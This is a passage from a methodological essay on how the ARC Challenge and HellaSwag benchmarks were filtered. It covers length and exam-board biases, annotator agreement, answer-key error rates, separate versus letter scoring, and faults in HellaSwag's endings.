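Most of the programs in the table work in a similar way. TupleInference, DecompAttn, DGEM and BiDAF analyse text in more elaborate ways, but all of them begin with sentences from a simple search. Clark and colleagues give this as part of the reason for the programs' poor Challenge scores. The exception is TableILP, which reasons over tables of science facts instead of retrieving sentences, and its gap is only 9 points.

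TableILP is weak evidence that the Challenge Set is hard mainly for programs that search. Its tables cover few of the topics, and it scores only 11 points above chance even on the Easy Set, so its scores on any two sets of questions can't differ much.

### Grade, length and exam board

The filter hardly selected for school grade. The average grade is 6.75 in the Challenge Set and 6.65 in the Easy Set. The largest difference is in seventh-grade questions, which make up 14.4% of the Challenge Set and 10.7% of the Easy Set.

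The filter selected for length. Answer options average 4.9 words in the Challenge Set and 3.7 in the Easy Set. Questions average 19.4 words in the Easy Set, and *Multi-class Hierarchical Question Classification for Multiple Choice Science Exams* (Xu, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) gives an average of 20.5 words for ARC as a whole. If both teams counted words the same way, Challenge questions must average 22 or 23 words.

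Both solvers would probably do worse on long options even if the science were equally simple. A sentence on the web is much more likely to contain the single word "pressure" than all of a seven-word option. The co-occurrence solver averages over every pair of pieces, so in a long option many uninformative pairs can outweigh a few telling ones. The longer options in Challenge questions therefore aren't necessarily a sign that the questions are a bit harder for people, even though Hase and colleagues included question length and answer length among their human measures of difficulty.

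The two sets also draw on exams in different proportions. The New York Regents exams supply 103 Challenge questions (4% of that set) and 422 Easy questions (8%). 20% of the New York questions are in the Challenge Set, compared with 33% of all questions and 42% of those from the Maryland School Assessment. The New York difference, at least, is unlikely to be due to chance.

Clark and colleagues don't discuss the reason. New York may write shorter or more factual questions. The web text may also have contained copies of some exams, so the search solver could find a question together with its answer. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, sampled ARC questions and found 39% of them online in the same or nearly the same words. But they searched today's web and did not report the figure by exam, so the explanation that exams were copied is only a guess.

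Whatever the cause, the Easy and Challenge sets differ in their mix of exam boards and in the length of their answer options, and a gap between Easy and Challenge scores partly reflects those differences. Attributing the gap to difficulty would require comparing questions from the same exam with answer options of similar length.

### Does the Challenge Set measure reasoning or search?

Clark and colleagues created the Challenge Set to encourage work on questions that need reasoning, because they thought simple programs were dominating the scores on existing science tests. A question that a search engine answers incorrectly may need reasoning, or it may have a straightforward answer that the search engine missed.

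Their own examples include both kinds. For the rocket question, the ARC Corpus has a sentence explaining that if you left Earth for the Moon, your weight would change but your mass would stay constant. This nearly answers the question, and a program mainly has to recognise that a rocket in space is in the same situation. Another question asks which factor will prompt an animal's fight-or-flight response, and the answer is competition for food. The corpus has sentences that describe competition as a threat and others that describe threats as triggers for the response, and a program has to find and combine both.

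Clark and colleagues estimated from an informal sample that the ARC Corpus mentions knowledge relevant to about 95% of the Challenge questions. So the knowledge is usually there in some form, but simple search fails to use it.

In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) tried to find out more exactly what the questions require. Ten annotators labelled 192 Challenge questions, with at least three annotators per question. They listed the types of knowledge (such as definitions, basic facts or causes) and reasoning that each question requires, in order of importance. The reasoning types included "multihop", for questions that need at least two separate pieces of evidence, and "question logic", for questions that make no sense without their options, such as "Which item below is not made from a material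 grown in nature?"

The annotators agreed moderately well on the knowledge labels. They all gave the same main label to 64 of the 192 questions, and Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.34. They agreed less on the reasoning labels, where the main label was unanimous for only 27 questions.

Boratko and colleagues report a kappa of −0.68 for the reasoning labels, which would mean that the annotators agreed far less often than they would by chance. This figure can't be right, because Fleiss' kappa can't go below −0.5 with three or more annotators per question. A majority agreed on the main reasoning label for 138 of the 192 questions, which implies a kappa of about 0.2 if we treat every question as having three annotators. The same rough method gives 0.36 for the knowledge labels, close to the published 0.34. So the annotators probably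 agreed about reasoning somewhat more often than they would by chance, but the labels are still too unreliable for fine distinctions.

When Boratko and colleagues combined the annotators' rankings, question logic came first for 63 questions and multihop for only 19. The annotators never unanimously ranked multihop first. This seems to conflict with the idea that Challenge questions typically require chaining several facts together, although the instructions told annotators to prefer most other labels over multihop when those labels applied.

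A more basic difficulty with labelling a question by the reasoning it needs is that the reasoning depends partly on what the search turns up. One of the questions asks how giant redwood trees change energy from one form to another. Boratko and colleagues point out that a program that finds the sentence "Trees change solar energy into chemical energy" only has to match words, while one that finds separate sentences saying that plants do this and that trees are plants has to combine two facts.

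They also compared six programs on the different types of question. The programs scored between 18% and 27% overall, about what guessing would give, and no type was clearly easier. Because every program was near chance on every type, the breakdown can't show much about which types are harder.

Their most informative experiment used 47 questions and DrQA, a program that answers a question by picking out a stretch of text from sentences it receives. The researchers then chose the option that overlapped most with this text. The same program got 7 questions right (15%) with sentences from an ordinary search and 27 right (57%) with sentences that the annotators had chosen.

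This is good evidence that search was a serious bottleneck, but it probably overstates how much a better search engine would help. The annotators wrote their own queries and could see which option was correct. For one question, an annotator searched for "metals are solid at room temperatures". To think of that query, the annotator had to work out which fact connects the question to the answer, which is a large part of the reasoning. The experiment was also small (the 95% confidence interval for the 57% runs from about 43% to 70%), and DrQA still failed 20 of the questions.

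Aristo, a later and much stronger program from the Allen Institute for AI, had similar problems. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reports that it answered nearly 80% of 1,151 development questions from the Regents exams and ARC correctly and failed the other 248. The researchers examined 30 of these failures by hand and found that failed search was the most common problem. In 17 cases, none of the sentences Aristo had retrieved supported the right answer. In 8 cases, the question mainly required reasoning about its own text, which search could not have helped with. Aristo had good support for the right answer and still chose a wrong one in only 4 cases. The sample mixes Easy and Challenge questions, so it doesn't give a figure for the Challenge Set.

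Another question is whether Easy questions need less reasoning. *WorldTree V2* (Xie, Thiem and colleagues, 2020) explains the answers to 5,114 ARC questions, listing every fact needed to get from the question to the answer. The explanations contain 5.6 facts on average. At least 2,524 of the explained questions must be Easy, because ARC has only 2,590 Challenge questions.

That number is less impressive than it sounds, because the explanations were meant to suit a five-year-old, and many of the facts are of the form "ice is a kind of solid". About 2.4 facts per question state the scientific principle involved. An average over both sets could also hide a difference between them. Still, many Easy questions seem to require several steps to answer from first principles. They are easy for the solvers because someone has already written the conclusion on the web.

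I think failed search explains more of the Challenge Set than failed reasoning does, at least for the programs of 2018. The two are hard to separate completely because knowing what to search for sometimes requires reasoning. Modern language models usually answer such questions from what they learned in training, so it may matter much less for them whether one sentence states the answer in the question's own words.

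### How many Challenge answers are wrong

The Challenge Set keeps 2,590 of ARC's 7,787 questions, so the survival share f is about one third. The share of wrong answer keys in the Challenge Set is then at most about three times the share in ARC as a whole, by the bound π/f. If 1% of ARC's keys are wrong, at most about 3% of the Challenge Set's are.

The true multiple is probably below three, because it reaches three only if both solvers miss the official answer to every mislabelled question. Suppose the solvers find the truly correct option as often on mislabelled questions as on others, and otherwise choose evenly among the remaining options. Both would then miss the official answer on 71% of the mislabelled questions, or on 78% if they always make the same mistake. The labelling error rate in the Challenge Set would then be 2.1 to 2.4 times the overall rate. The multiple could be even lower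 if the official answer is a natural mistake that also appears on the web.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic check of ARC's answer keys, so π is unknown. There is some reason to expect it to be low, because the questions come from real exams, and exam boards have strong incentives to get their keys right when teachers, parents and pupils complain about errors. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam wrote new questions for prize money, and its filter was much stricter than ARC's. The Challenge Set should therefore have a much smaller share of wrong labels than Humanity's Last Exam, though copying mistakes could have been introduced when the exams were turned into a dataset.

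Balepur and colleagues came closest to an audit when they used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, with up to 1,000 questions from each, against 19 rules for writing exam questions. The models flagged 6.4% of the ARC questions for breaking the rule that a question must have exactly one best answer, compared with 45% for CommonsenseQA and 59% for QASC, both written by crowd workers. They also flagged 43% of the ARC questions for breaking at least two rules, but many of the rules concern style, and the most common fault in ARC was unnecessary information in the question.

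The 6.4% is a fairly uncertain estimate of the share of questions that are ambiguous, not the share with wrong answer keys. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that judged this rule, agreed with human annotators 79% of the time across all the rules, so a fair number of the flagged questions may be fine, and it may have missed others. Balepur and colleagues do not give separate figures for Easy and Challenge questions. If their sample represents ARC as a whole, up to 19% of the Challenge Set could be ambiguous. If they sampled only Challenge questions, the figure for that set is 6.4%. Checking a few hundred questions from each set by hand would settle this with modest effort.

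## Why the gap between ARC Easy and ARC Challenge depends on how options are shown

Researchers score language models on ARC in two main ways, and the choice between them can change a model's Challenge score by 30 points or more. The choice usually changes the Easy score by less, so it also affects how much harder the Challenge Set appears.

### Separate scoring and letter scoring

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In separate scoring, the prompt contains the question without its options. The researcher appends each option separately, such as "pressure" for the barometer question, and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens to get a probability for the whole option. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

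An option's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer options tend to score lower. Researchers therefore often divide the log probability by the number of tokens or characters. Suppose a one-token option has a probability of 5%, and each token of a two-token option has a probability of 10%. The short option has the higher raw probability (5% against 1%), but the long one has the higher log probability per token (ln 0.01 / 2 = −2.3 against ln 0.05 = −3.0). Another correction compares the option's probability after the question with its probability after only the word "Answer:".

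score(a) = ln [ P(a | question) / P(a | "Answer:") ]

This is a form of pointwise mutual information, which ARC's co-occurrence solver also used, but a language model calculates it for the whole option at once.

In letter scoring, the prompt lists all the options with labels, usually A to D, and the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters. This method needs no correction for answer length, and it's closer to how pupils take the test.

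Borchmann illustrates the problem with separate scoring using the question "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" and the option "puppy". A puppy is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they include a horse, so one can't judge the option without seeing the others. By contrast, one can decide whether a jar of pickles "contains only a solution" without seeing the other options.

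### How much the format changes the gap

Borchmann had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o sort ARC's questions by whether answering them requires comparing options. It classified 31% of the Challenge Set and 21% of the Easy Set as requiring comparison. When Borchmann switched from separate scoring to letter scoring, Llama 3.1 70B's Challenge score rose from 64% to 93%. Across the models tested, the gap between Easy and Challenge scores shrank by a factor of up to six.

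Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) had found much the same a few months earlier in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models. When each option was scored separately, Llama 3 70B got 89.6% on Easy and 69.0% on Challenge questions, a gap of 20.6 points. When it chose among lettered options, it got 97.7% and 93.7%, a gap of 4.0 points.

The gap also depends on the correction for length. Across the 15 models that Gu and colleagues tested, the gap averages 31 points when each option's score is divided by its number of characters and 21 points with the mutual information score. Most of that reduction comes from lower Easy scores rather than higher Challenge scores.

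Letter scoring doesn't suit every model. Falcon-7B scored 80.6% on Easy and 49.7% on Challenge with separate scoring, but 25.3% and 27.2% with letter scoring, about what guessing would give. Its gap disappeared because it couldn't use the letter format. Gu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model throughout its training on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Its letter scores stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, but its scores with separate scoring began improving well before that. Developers of small models therefore have a good reason to use separate scoring.

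### Scores that changed format under the same name

Reports on new models rarely specify the format used for ARC. Borchmann tried to work it out by running the models in both formats and comparing the results with the published Challenge scores.

| Model | Published | Separate | Letters | Closer match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4% | 57.4% | 79.6% | separate |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9% | 64.2% | 91.3% | letters |
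| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.7% | 59.9% | 83.3% | separate |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3% | 70.7% | 91.8% | letters |
| DeepSeek 67B | 59.0% | 60.1% | 84.6% | separate |
| DeepSeek V2 | 92.4% | 70.3% | 92.2% | letters |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 65.8% | 90.0% | separate |

(Borchmann's own table puts DeepSeek 67B under letters, which looks like a slip, since the published score is within about a point of the separate one.)

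This evidence is indirect, but the two formats give such different scores that most of the matches are hard to doubt. The match for Gemma 2 is the least certain, because its published score is nearly six points from the closer of the two formats' scores. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek all appear to have switched formats between model generations.

Llama 3 70B's published score is 35.5 points higher than Llama 2 70B's. In Borchmann's measurements, the difference is 6.8 points when each option is scored separately and 11.7 points when the model answers with a letter.

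Gu and colleagues found the same problem in scores reported under the same name. Meta's documentation gives Llama 3 8B a "25-shot" Challenge score of 78.6%, while a public leaderboard gives 60.2%. Both put 25 answered examples before each question, but Meta had the model choose a lettered option and the leaderboard scored each option separately. Meta also rescored some Llama 2 models with letters for the same documentation, so its comparison between generations was consistent. Llama 2 13B scores 67.6% there and 49.4% in the original Llama 2 paper.

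### Did ARC's filter select for this?

A likely reason for the larger effect on the Challenge Set is that both of ARC's filter solvers scored options one at a time. Neither Borchmann nor Clark and colleagues tested this inference. A question entered the Challenge Set if this method didn't give the right option the highest score, so the set should contain more questions that the method handles badly, including comparison questions.

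GPT-4o's classification fits this explanation. If its percentages are right, about 42% of ARC's comparison questions are in the Challenge Set, versus 30% of the other questions.

But comparison questions can't explain the whole effect. If letters helped only on those questions, and equally in both sets, the gap could narrow by at most 10 points, because the share of comparison questions differs by 10 points between the sets. In Gu and colleagues' figures, the gap for Llama 3 70B narrows by 16.6 points. Llama 3.1 70B also gains 29 points on the Challenge Set, where comparison questions make up 31% of the total. To gain that much from those questions alone, it would have had to go from failing nearly all of them to answering nearly all of them correctly.

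Other questions must therefore benefit from letters too. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) found further evidence of this in *Models Know Models Best*. They wrote rules for deciding which questions need their options, trained a classifier on the resulting labels, and used separate scoring for questions it classified as not needing them. On the Challenge Set, 21 of 22 models did worse with this method than with the better format throughout, and the average loss was 3.5 points.

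This is still compatible with the inference about the filter, because ARC's solvers could fail a question for several reasons. In the mineral question, for example, a language model that scores "hardness" without seeing the other options might make the same mistake as the solvers. If the prompt includes all four options, the model may more easily identify luster as the only visible property.

Some evidence also counts against the inference. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the mutual information score was the best form of separate scoring for 10 of the 15 models on Challenge questions and for none on Easy questions. It might be expected to do especially badly on Challenge questions, since one of the filter solvers used a similar quantity. The objection is only mild, because a language model's score for a whole option is very different from the solver's average over pairs of words.

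Letters also help on tests that nobody filtered this way. Lee and colleagues found that letters raised scores by an average of 36 points on the Challenge Set, 27 on the Easy Set and 24 on MMLU. The filter can plausibly explain why the gain is largest on the Challenge Set, but it can't explain why letters help in general.

A direct test would be to filter all 7,787 questions twice with the same model, once by its failures under separate scoring and once by its failures with lettered options, keeping the same number of questions each time. If the inference is right, the hard split from separate scoring will contain more comparison questions, and other models' scores on it will depend more on the format. A second test would compare Easy and Challenge questions from the same exam with options of similar length. Questions such as "Which best explains...?" often have long options, and ARC's filter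 also favoured long options, so the higher share of comparison questions might be a side effect of length.

### How reliable the 31% and 21% are

Both percentages depend on one model's judgement, and the category is fairly loose. GPT-4o classified "Which best describes the structure of an atom?" as requiring comparison because of the word "best". But if the other three descriptions are false, a reader can recognise the true one without comparing them. The instructions also contain a mistake. They label an example about rock in contact with an igneous intrusion as "unanswerable" without the other options, but the explanation beside it says each option is easy to verify.

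The human labels from Boratko and colleagues give some support to the Challenge figure. In their sample, 63 questions (33%) were labelled "question logic" and make no sense without their options, and a separate label for comparisons came first for another 11 questions. However, their reasoning labels were unreliable, and they labelled no Easy questions. Only GPT-4o's labels support the claim that matters for the filter, which is that the share is higher in the Challenge Set than in the Easy Set.

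### How much of the gap is left

Lee and colleagues report some of the most recent scores for both sets in both formats. The prompts for the models in this table had no answered examples.

| Model | Easy / Challenge, separate | Gap in points | Easy / Challenge, letters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% / 35.5% | 19.5 | 67.4% / 44.3% | 23.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 49.7% / 30.4% | 19.3 | 71.6% / 52.1% | 19.6 |
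| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% / 41.9% | 21.9 | 91.9% / 79.4% | 12.4 |
| Qwen3 14B Base | 62.2% / 42.1% | 20.1 | 98.0% / 93.6% | 4.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B Instruct | 73.2% / 51.2% | 22.0 | 98.2% / 93.9% | 4.3 |

With separate scoring, the gap is about 20 points for every model here. Adding ten answered examples to the prompt raises Qwen3 14B Base's separate scores on both ARC Easy and ARC Challenge by about 25 points but leaves a gap of 20.7 points. With letters, the gap is just over 4 points for the two strongest models and doesn't shrink for the two weakest. Much stronger models now exist, and their gap in points is probably even smaller.

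A gap in points has to shrink as both scores approach 100%, though, so it helps to compare error rates too. With letters, Qwen3 14B Base gets 6.4% of the Challenge questions wrong (about 75 questions) and 2.0% of the Easy ones (about 48), so it is about three times as likely to fail a Challenge question. With separate scoring, it is only 1.5 times as likely. For Llama 3 70B, the ratio is about three in both formats.

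Borchmann concludes that the perceived difficulty of ARC Challenge was "primarily an artifact of the evaluation method". This is right about the low scores, but it goes too far if it means the two sets are about equally hard for models. Good models still fail Challenge questions more often than Easy ones, even when the prompt shows all the options.

Some of the remaining failures may be due to wrong answer keys. If 1% of ARC's keys are wrong overall, then by the earlier estimate a little over 2% are wrong in the Challenge Set and under 0.5% in the Easy Set. If a model failed all of these questions, wrong keys alone would account for nearly 2 points of the 4.4-point gap.

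Letter scoring may also make questions too easy. Borchmann acknowledges that it could help models exploit patterns among the options, and that the order of the options can affect the answer. A model that scores well this way therefore might not be able to answer the same questions without seeing the options.

### What to report before calling the gap difficulty

Some papers still score each option separately, so an Easy or Challenge score means little without its format. *MIRA* (2026) scores both full test sets this way, dividing by the number of characters, and says so clearly. *Arkios* (2026), which describes a small English–Nepali model, reports Easy scores with and without the length correction. The correction lowers the score from 68.5% to 64.2% with no examples in the prompt, but raises it from 72.5% to 73.5% with ten. *Arkios* also mentions an earlier Challenge score of 43.4% on a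 sample of 500 questions, but nobody recorded whether that score was corrected for length.

The format may not fully explain a score. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports 40.4% for Qwen3 8B on 500 Challenge questions, while Lee and colleagues report 91.2% with lettered options. The cause isn't clear, but Phi-4-Reasoning scored 27.4% in the first evaluation, close to chance, which suggests a problem with the prompts or answer extraction.

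A researcher should at least report the exact prompt, the number of answered examples, the length correction and the number of questions, and use the same method for both sets. Gu and colleagues' standard doesn't quite keep the method the same, because it uses each model's better format on each set and, when options are scored separately, recommends correcting by mutual information on Challenge and by characters on Easy. That is reasonable for getting the best score on each set, but it makes the difference between the two scores harder to interpret.

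It would also help to report both formats, check that the model scores well above chance when it answers by letter, and give error rates alongside the gap in points. If the gap remains, the model does worse on Challenge questions under those conditions. Attributing the gap to difficulty also requires checking the answer keys and comparing Easy and Challenge questions that come from the same exams and have similar options.

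## How HellaSwag selects wrong endings, and what the endings look like

HellaSwag uses a filter model to select wrong endings, whereas ARC used solvers to sort whole questions. HellaSwag therefore does not drop any passages for being easy. Its method is an updated version of SWAG's.

### The SWAG algorithm

A SWAG item begins with the caption of a video clip and the first words of the next caption, such as "He pours the raw egg batter into the pan. He". The right ending is the rest of the second caption, in which he lifts the pan and moves it around. In one wrong ending he "stirs the dough into a kite", and in another he "swirls the stir under the adhesive".

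People wrote the captions, some for YouTube clips and some for films. A language model wrote the distractors. It produced 1,023 candidate endings per item, and the algorithm works with nine of them at a time. *SWAG* gives these steps:

1. Split the items at random into a training portion (80%) and a test portion (20%).
2. Train the filter model on the training portion to tell true endings from generated ones.
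3. Run it on the test portion. A generated ending counts as easy if the model scores it below the true ending.
4. For each test item, swap two easy endings for unused candidates that the model scores higher.
5. Make a new random split and repeat until the model's accuracy stops falling.

Because each round splits the data anew, every item eventually ends up in the test portion. The finished dataset should therefore be difficult for the filter model under any later split into training and test data. For SWAG, the filter model's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly 25%, which is chance.

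The filter model combined four small programs, none of which received the text of the first caption. Three received only the second sentence. The fourth received the lengths of the texts and a language model's measure of how predictable they were, including how well the ending followed from the caption. SWAG chose this design deliberately, to remove giveaways of style and leave the differences in meaning. The distractors that survived were therefore those that these programs couldn't recognise by style. ARC's solvers, by contrast, were designed to answer the question.

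Crowd workers then checked each item by ranking the true ending against five generated ones. The team kept the item if the worker ranked the true ending first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time. Workers called 9.1% of the generated endings gibberish, and the team removed those. But workers also called 33.3% of the generated endings likely, so many SWAG distractors are possible continuations that are just less likely than the true one. When a worker ranked a generated ending first and the true one second, the team added a training question with the generated ending as its official answer. These questions make up 25,618 of the 113,557.

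That check was fairly light, since only one worker looked at most items. But SWAG also took 100 items that the best model failed and asked five workers to choose between the official ending and the model's. The workers preferred the official ending 94% of the time, although they gave "both seem equally likely" as the reason in 12% of cases, so few of that model's failures can have been due to wrong labels.

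### Why SWAG fell so quickly

The best system in the SWAG paper scored 59.2%, while people scored 88%. Later in 2018, Google released BERT, a language model trained on Wikipedia and books, and it scored over 86% after further training on SWAG.

To find out how, Zellers and colleagues trained and tested BERT on altered versions of the dataset. With the full items, it got 86.7% right. With only the four endings and no context, it still got 74.8%. Shuffling the words of each ending but keeping the context lowered its score by less than 10 points. With shuffled endings and no context, it got 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier system had scored with the full items.

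Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, independently found the same pattern. Their BERT model scored 80.9% with the context and 70.0% without it. They also looked through the generated endings and found repeated words and other signs of machine writing that the filter had missed.

Replacing the weak filter model with a stronger one would not have been enough. Zellers and colleagues reran the algorithm on SWAG's generator with BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, as the filter model. Its accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the old generator hadn't written enough convincing endings to choose from. When they used endings from OpenAI's first GPT model instead, accuracy fell below 30%.

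The HellaSwag paper concludes that BERT had learned the style of SWAG's generator during training and little common sense. As further support, BERT trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, and only 28% on the part drawn from source material that SWAG lacks.

There is strong evidence that the endings alone reveal a lot about which one is correct. The evidence that BERT used little else is weaker, because adding the context cut its error rate from 25.2% to 13.3%. A model can also have legitimate reasons for succeeding without the context. For example, *SWAG* mentions an ending in which a man is "getting out of the horse", which a reader can reject without knowing what came before. It is harder to justify the score on shuffled endings this way, although "dough" and "kite" are an unlikely pair in any order.

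### What HellaSwag changed

For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues replaced both models. GPT wrote the wrong endings, and BERT-Large was the filter model, restarted from its pretrained state in each round. They also dropped the film captions, kept the YouTube captions (from the ActivityNet collection), and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.

The WikiHow items are longer, with up to three sentences of context and two-sentence endings. The filter lowered BERT's accuracy to 35% with one-sentence endings, about 40% with two sentences, and about 50% with three. A longer ending gives GPT more chances to write something absurd, which helps BERT but helps people more. Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences as a compromise, aiming for a length at which people notice the absurdity but BERT mostly fails to detect it.

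The context of one WikiHow item advises blaming technology as an excuse for unfinished homework. The right ending says that most people, including teachers, have had technical problems. BERT gave a higher score to a wrong ending, which says the excuse may be more believable if you are flying at high speed on a plane and need a traffic report. That ending contains many words related to technology but makes no sense.

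Before any human checking, the two sources gave very different results:

| After filtering, before human checks | BERT-Large | People |
|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | 25.5% | 60% |
| WikiHow | 41.1% | 93.5% |

The ActivityNet row is some of the clearest evidence of what a filter keeps if nobody intervenes. BERT scored at chance, but people also chose a wrong ending on 40% of the items, even when five of them voted. Many of those endings had passed the filter because they were reasonable.

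So Zellers and colleagues had workers go over the items in several rounds. A worker saw the true ending and five generated ones. The team kept the three generated endings that workers liked least and replaced the other two. At the end they kept the 25,000 ActivityNet items and 45,000 WikiHow items on which workers seemed most likely to pick the true ending. People's accuracy on ActivityNet rose to 94%. BERT's accuracy rose too, and on the ActivityNet part of the final test set it scored 51.7%. (It also trained for longer by then, so the checks may not explain the whole increase.)

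The filter kept endings that BERT scored as plausible, and from those the workers' ratings kept the ones that people found least convincing. This explains why so many HellaSwag distractors are on topic but ridiculous. Both selections also built in part of the gap between human and model accuracy, since people's 95.6% comes from items that the team had chosen because people got them right.

### Launch scores and what happened next

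When HellaSwag launched in May 2019, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and GPT scored 41.7%. Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from existing models and estimated that, without better algorithms, reaching human accuracy would take over 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics card.

Two months later, in July 2019, RoBERTa scored 85.2% on the leaderboard kept by Zellers and colleagues. RoBERTa is essentially BERT trained for longer on more text. GPT-4 reached 95.3% in March 2023, level with human accuracy.

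Zellers and colleagues point out that BERT-Large was still the best of the models they tried, even though the endings had been selected against it. If the endings had exploited only BERT's weaknesses, the other models should have beaten it. This is a reasonable argument that the difficulty was not peculiar to BERT among the models of early 2019. But when they filtered the WikiHow items with BERT-Base, which has about a third as many parameters, BERT-Large scored 63%, compared with about 41% when it did the filtering itself. A model moderately better than the filter model therefore recovers a lot of the lost accuracy, and RoBERTa's result two months later fits this.

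The leaderboard also gives separate scores for the two sources:

| Test accuracy | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| BERT-Large (May 2019) | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| RoBERTa (July 2019) | 74.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 90.1% | 98.0% |

WikiHow items were harder than ActivityNet items for BERT but are much easier for later models. ActivityNet supplies about 35% of the test items but, on these figures, nearly three quarters of those GPT-4 failed. One possible reason is that the ActivityNet items contain more mistakes.

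### Errors in the finished items

Surge AI, a company that sells human data labelling, had its workers check 300 random items from the validation set, the portion that most people use for testing. One item describes men playing lacrosse on a large green field. The official ending is "are running side to side of the ield playing lacrosse trying to score". One distractor is "are in a field running around playing lacrosse", which is at least as good and has no typo.

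The workers found errors in 107 of the 300 items, or 36% (with a sample this small, anything from about 30% to 41% is plausible). The ActivityNet items were the worst. The figure combines two kinds of fault that have opposite effects on difficulty. Surge AI counted an item as faulty if a distractor seemed as good as the official answer, which makes the item harder. It also counted an item as faulty if people could rule out a distractor without reading the context, which makes the item easier but doesn't suggest that the official answer is wrong. Surge AI doesn't say how many items had each fault.

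*What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) distinguished between types of fault and covered all 10,042 validation items. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, answer a list of questions about each item.

| Fault | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Ungrammatical context | 39.7% |
| Grammar error in at least one wrong ending | 39.4% |
| Several equally good answers | 21.1% |
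| Grammar error in the official ending | 6.1% |
| No sensible ending at all | 4.1% |
| Wrong official answer | 3.7% |

Only some of these faults can come from adversarial filtering. People wrote the contexts and the official endings, including the lacrosse answer with the typo, and GPT wrote only the wrong endings. The filter never changed a context, so the ungrammatical contexts must come from the captions and articles or from the way the team cut them up. For example, an ActivityNet context stops in the middle of a sentence that starts in lower case, and an annotator might well count that as an error.

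The contrast between 39.4% and 6.1% overstates how much more often the generated text contains errors, because each item has three wrong endings and only one right one. If each wrong ending were as clean as the official ending, about 17% of items would still have an error in at least one of the three. Assuming that errors occur independently, the 39.4% figure implies that about 15% of individual wrong endings contain one, roughly two and a half times the rate for official endings. The true rate is higher if errors cluster in the same items.

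The remaining difference is probably real, since GPT did write worse English than the people it imitated. The workers' ratings are more likely than the filter to have widened it, because the team kept the endings that workers liked least, and people tend to dislike ungrammatical sentences. A filter model that looks for signs of machine writing should, if anything, remove ungrammatical endings, unless the human captions contain so many errors that bad grammar is no clue.

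Testing this would require grading the endings as GPT wrote them, after the filter, and again after the human checks. Chizhov and colleagues graded only the final endings, as did Surge AI. Without grades for the unfiltered endings, nobody can tell how much the filter contributed to the flaws and how much came from the generator or the human checks.

Claude's annotations are another weak point, because the prompt told it which answer was official. That may have made Claude less likely to call that answer wrong, so the 3.7% could be too low. It could also have made Claude less likely to flag grammatical errors in the official ending.

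By contrast, the 21.1% figure for items with several good answers seems too high if it means that people couldn't choose between those answers. When two endings are equally good, people voting should pick the official one only about half the time. Their votes differed from the official answer on about 4% of items, so at most about 9% of items could have two equally good endings. This estimate is rough because Zellers and colleagues measured human accuracy on only 400 items and had earlier dropped workers who tended to prefer the generated endings. If the remaining workers also took the final test, they had already shown that they agreed with the official answers. So a fair number of HellaSwag items are ambiguous, but probably fewer than a fifth.

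### Answering without the question

Chizhov and colleagues also removed the context from each item, or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler, and ran the models again. On average, about 68% of the predictions stayed the same. They argue that HellaSwag can't be measuring common-sense reasoning if most answers don't depend on the text that is supposed to require it.

This overstates the case a little, because a model that scores well both with and without the context has to give the same answer on many items. Qwen2.5 32B, one of the larger models tested, got 84% right with the real context and 63% with the filler. With those scores, it must have answered at least 47% of the items correctly both times, and it actually gave the same answer on 71%. The context turned a wrong answer into a right one on 23% of the items and did the opposite on 2%. So the context matters a good deal for about a quarter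 of the dataset, and the model's error rate with it is less than half the rate with the filler.

But 63% is still a very high score for a model that hasn't seen the question. Other models show a similar result. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the lettered options from HellaSwag, MMLU and the ARC Challenge Set. Llama 2 70B got the highest score on any of the three, 58.5% on HellaSwag. Balepur et al. suspect this is because only HellaSwag combines human-written right answers with machine-written wrong ones, which gives the right answers a distinct style.

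They tested two other explanations, one of which was that the models had memorised the test. They replaced all four options with copies of the right answer, or with blanks, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models scored at about chance, which makes simple memorisation unlikely, though a model might have remembered the text of the answer rather than its letter.

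The other explanation is that a model may work out from the options what the question must have been, and then answer that. When Balepur and colleagues had models first write a question and then answer it, three of the four did better on HellaSwag than when they chose directly among the options. If three endings are incoherent and the fourth describes somebody shaving, it isn't hard to guess that the passage was about shaving. That takes some knowledge of the world, although not the kind HellaSwag is supposed to test. A high score without the question therefore shows that the item can be answered in an unintended way, but not that the model relied on grammar or word choice.

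Adversarial filtering was meant to prevent such giveaways, but it removed only the ones BERT could learn from the training data in 2019, and later models find others. AFLite, which deletes whole items, has the same limit. The human checks probably put some giveaways back, since people can often reject an ending without the context if they reject it at a glance.

### GoldenSwag and the missing easy half

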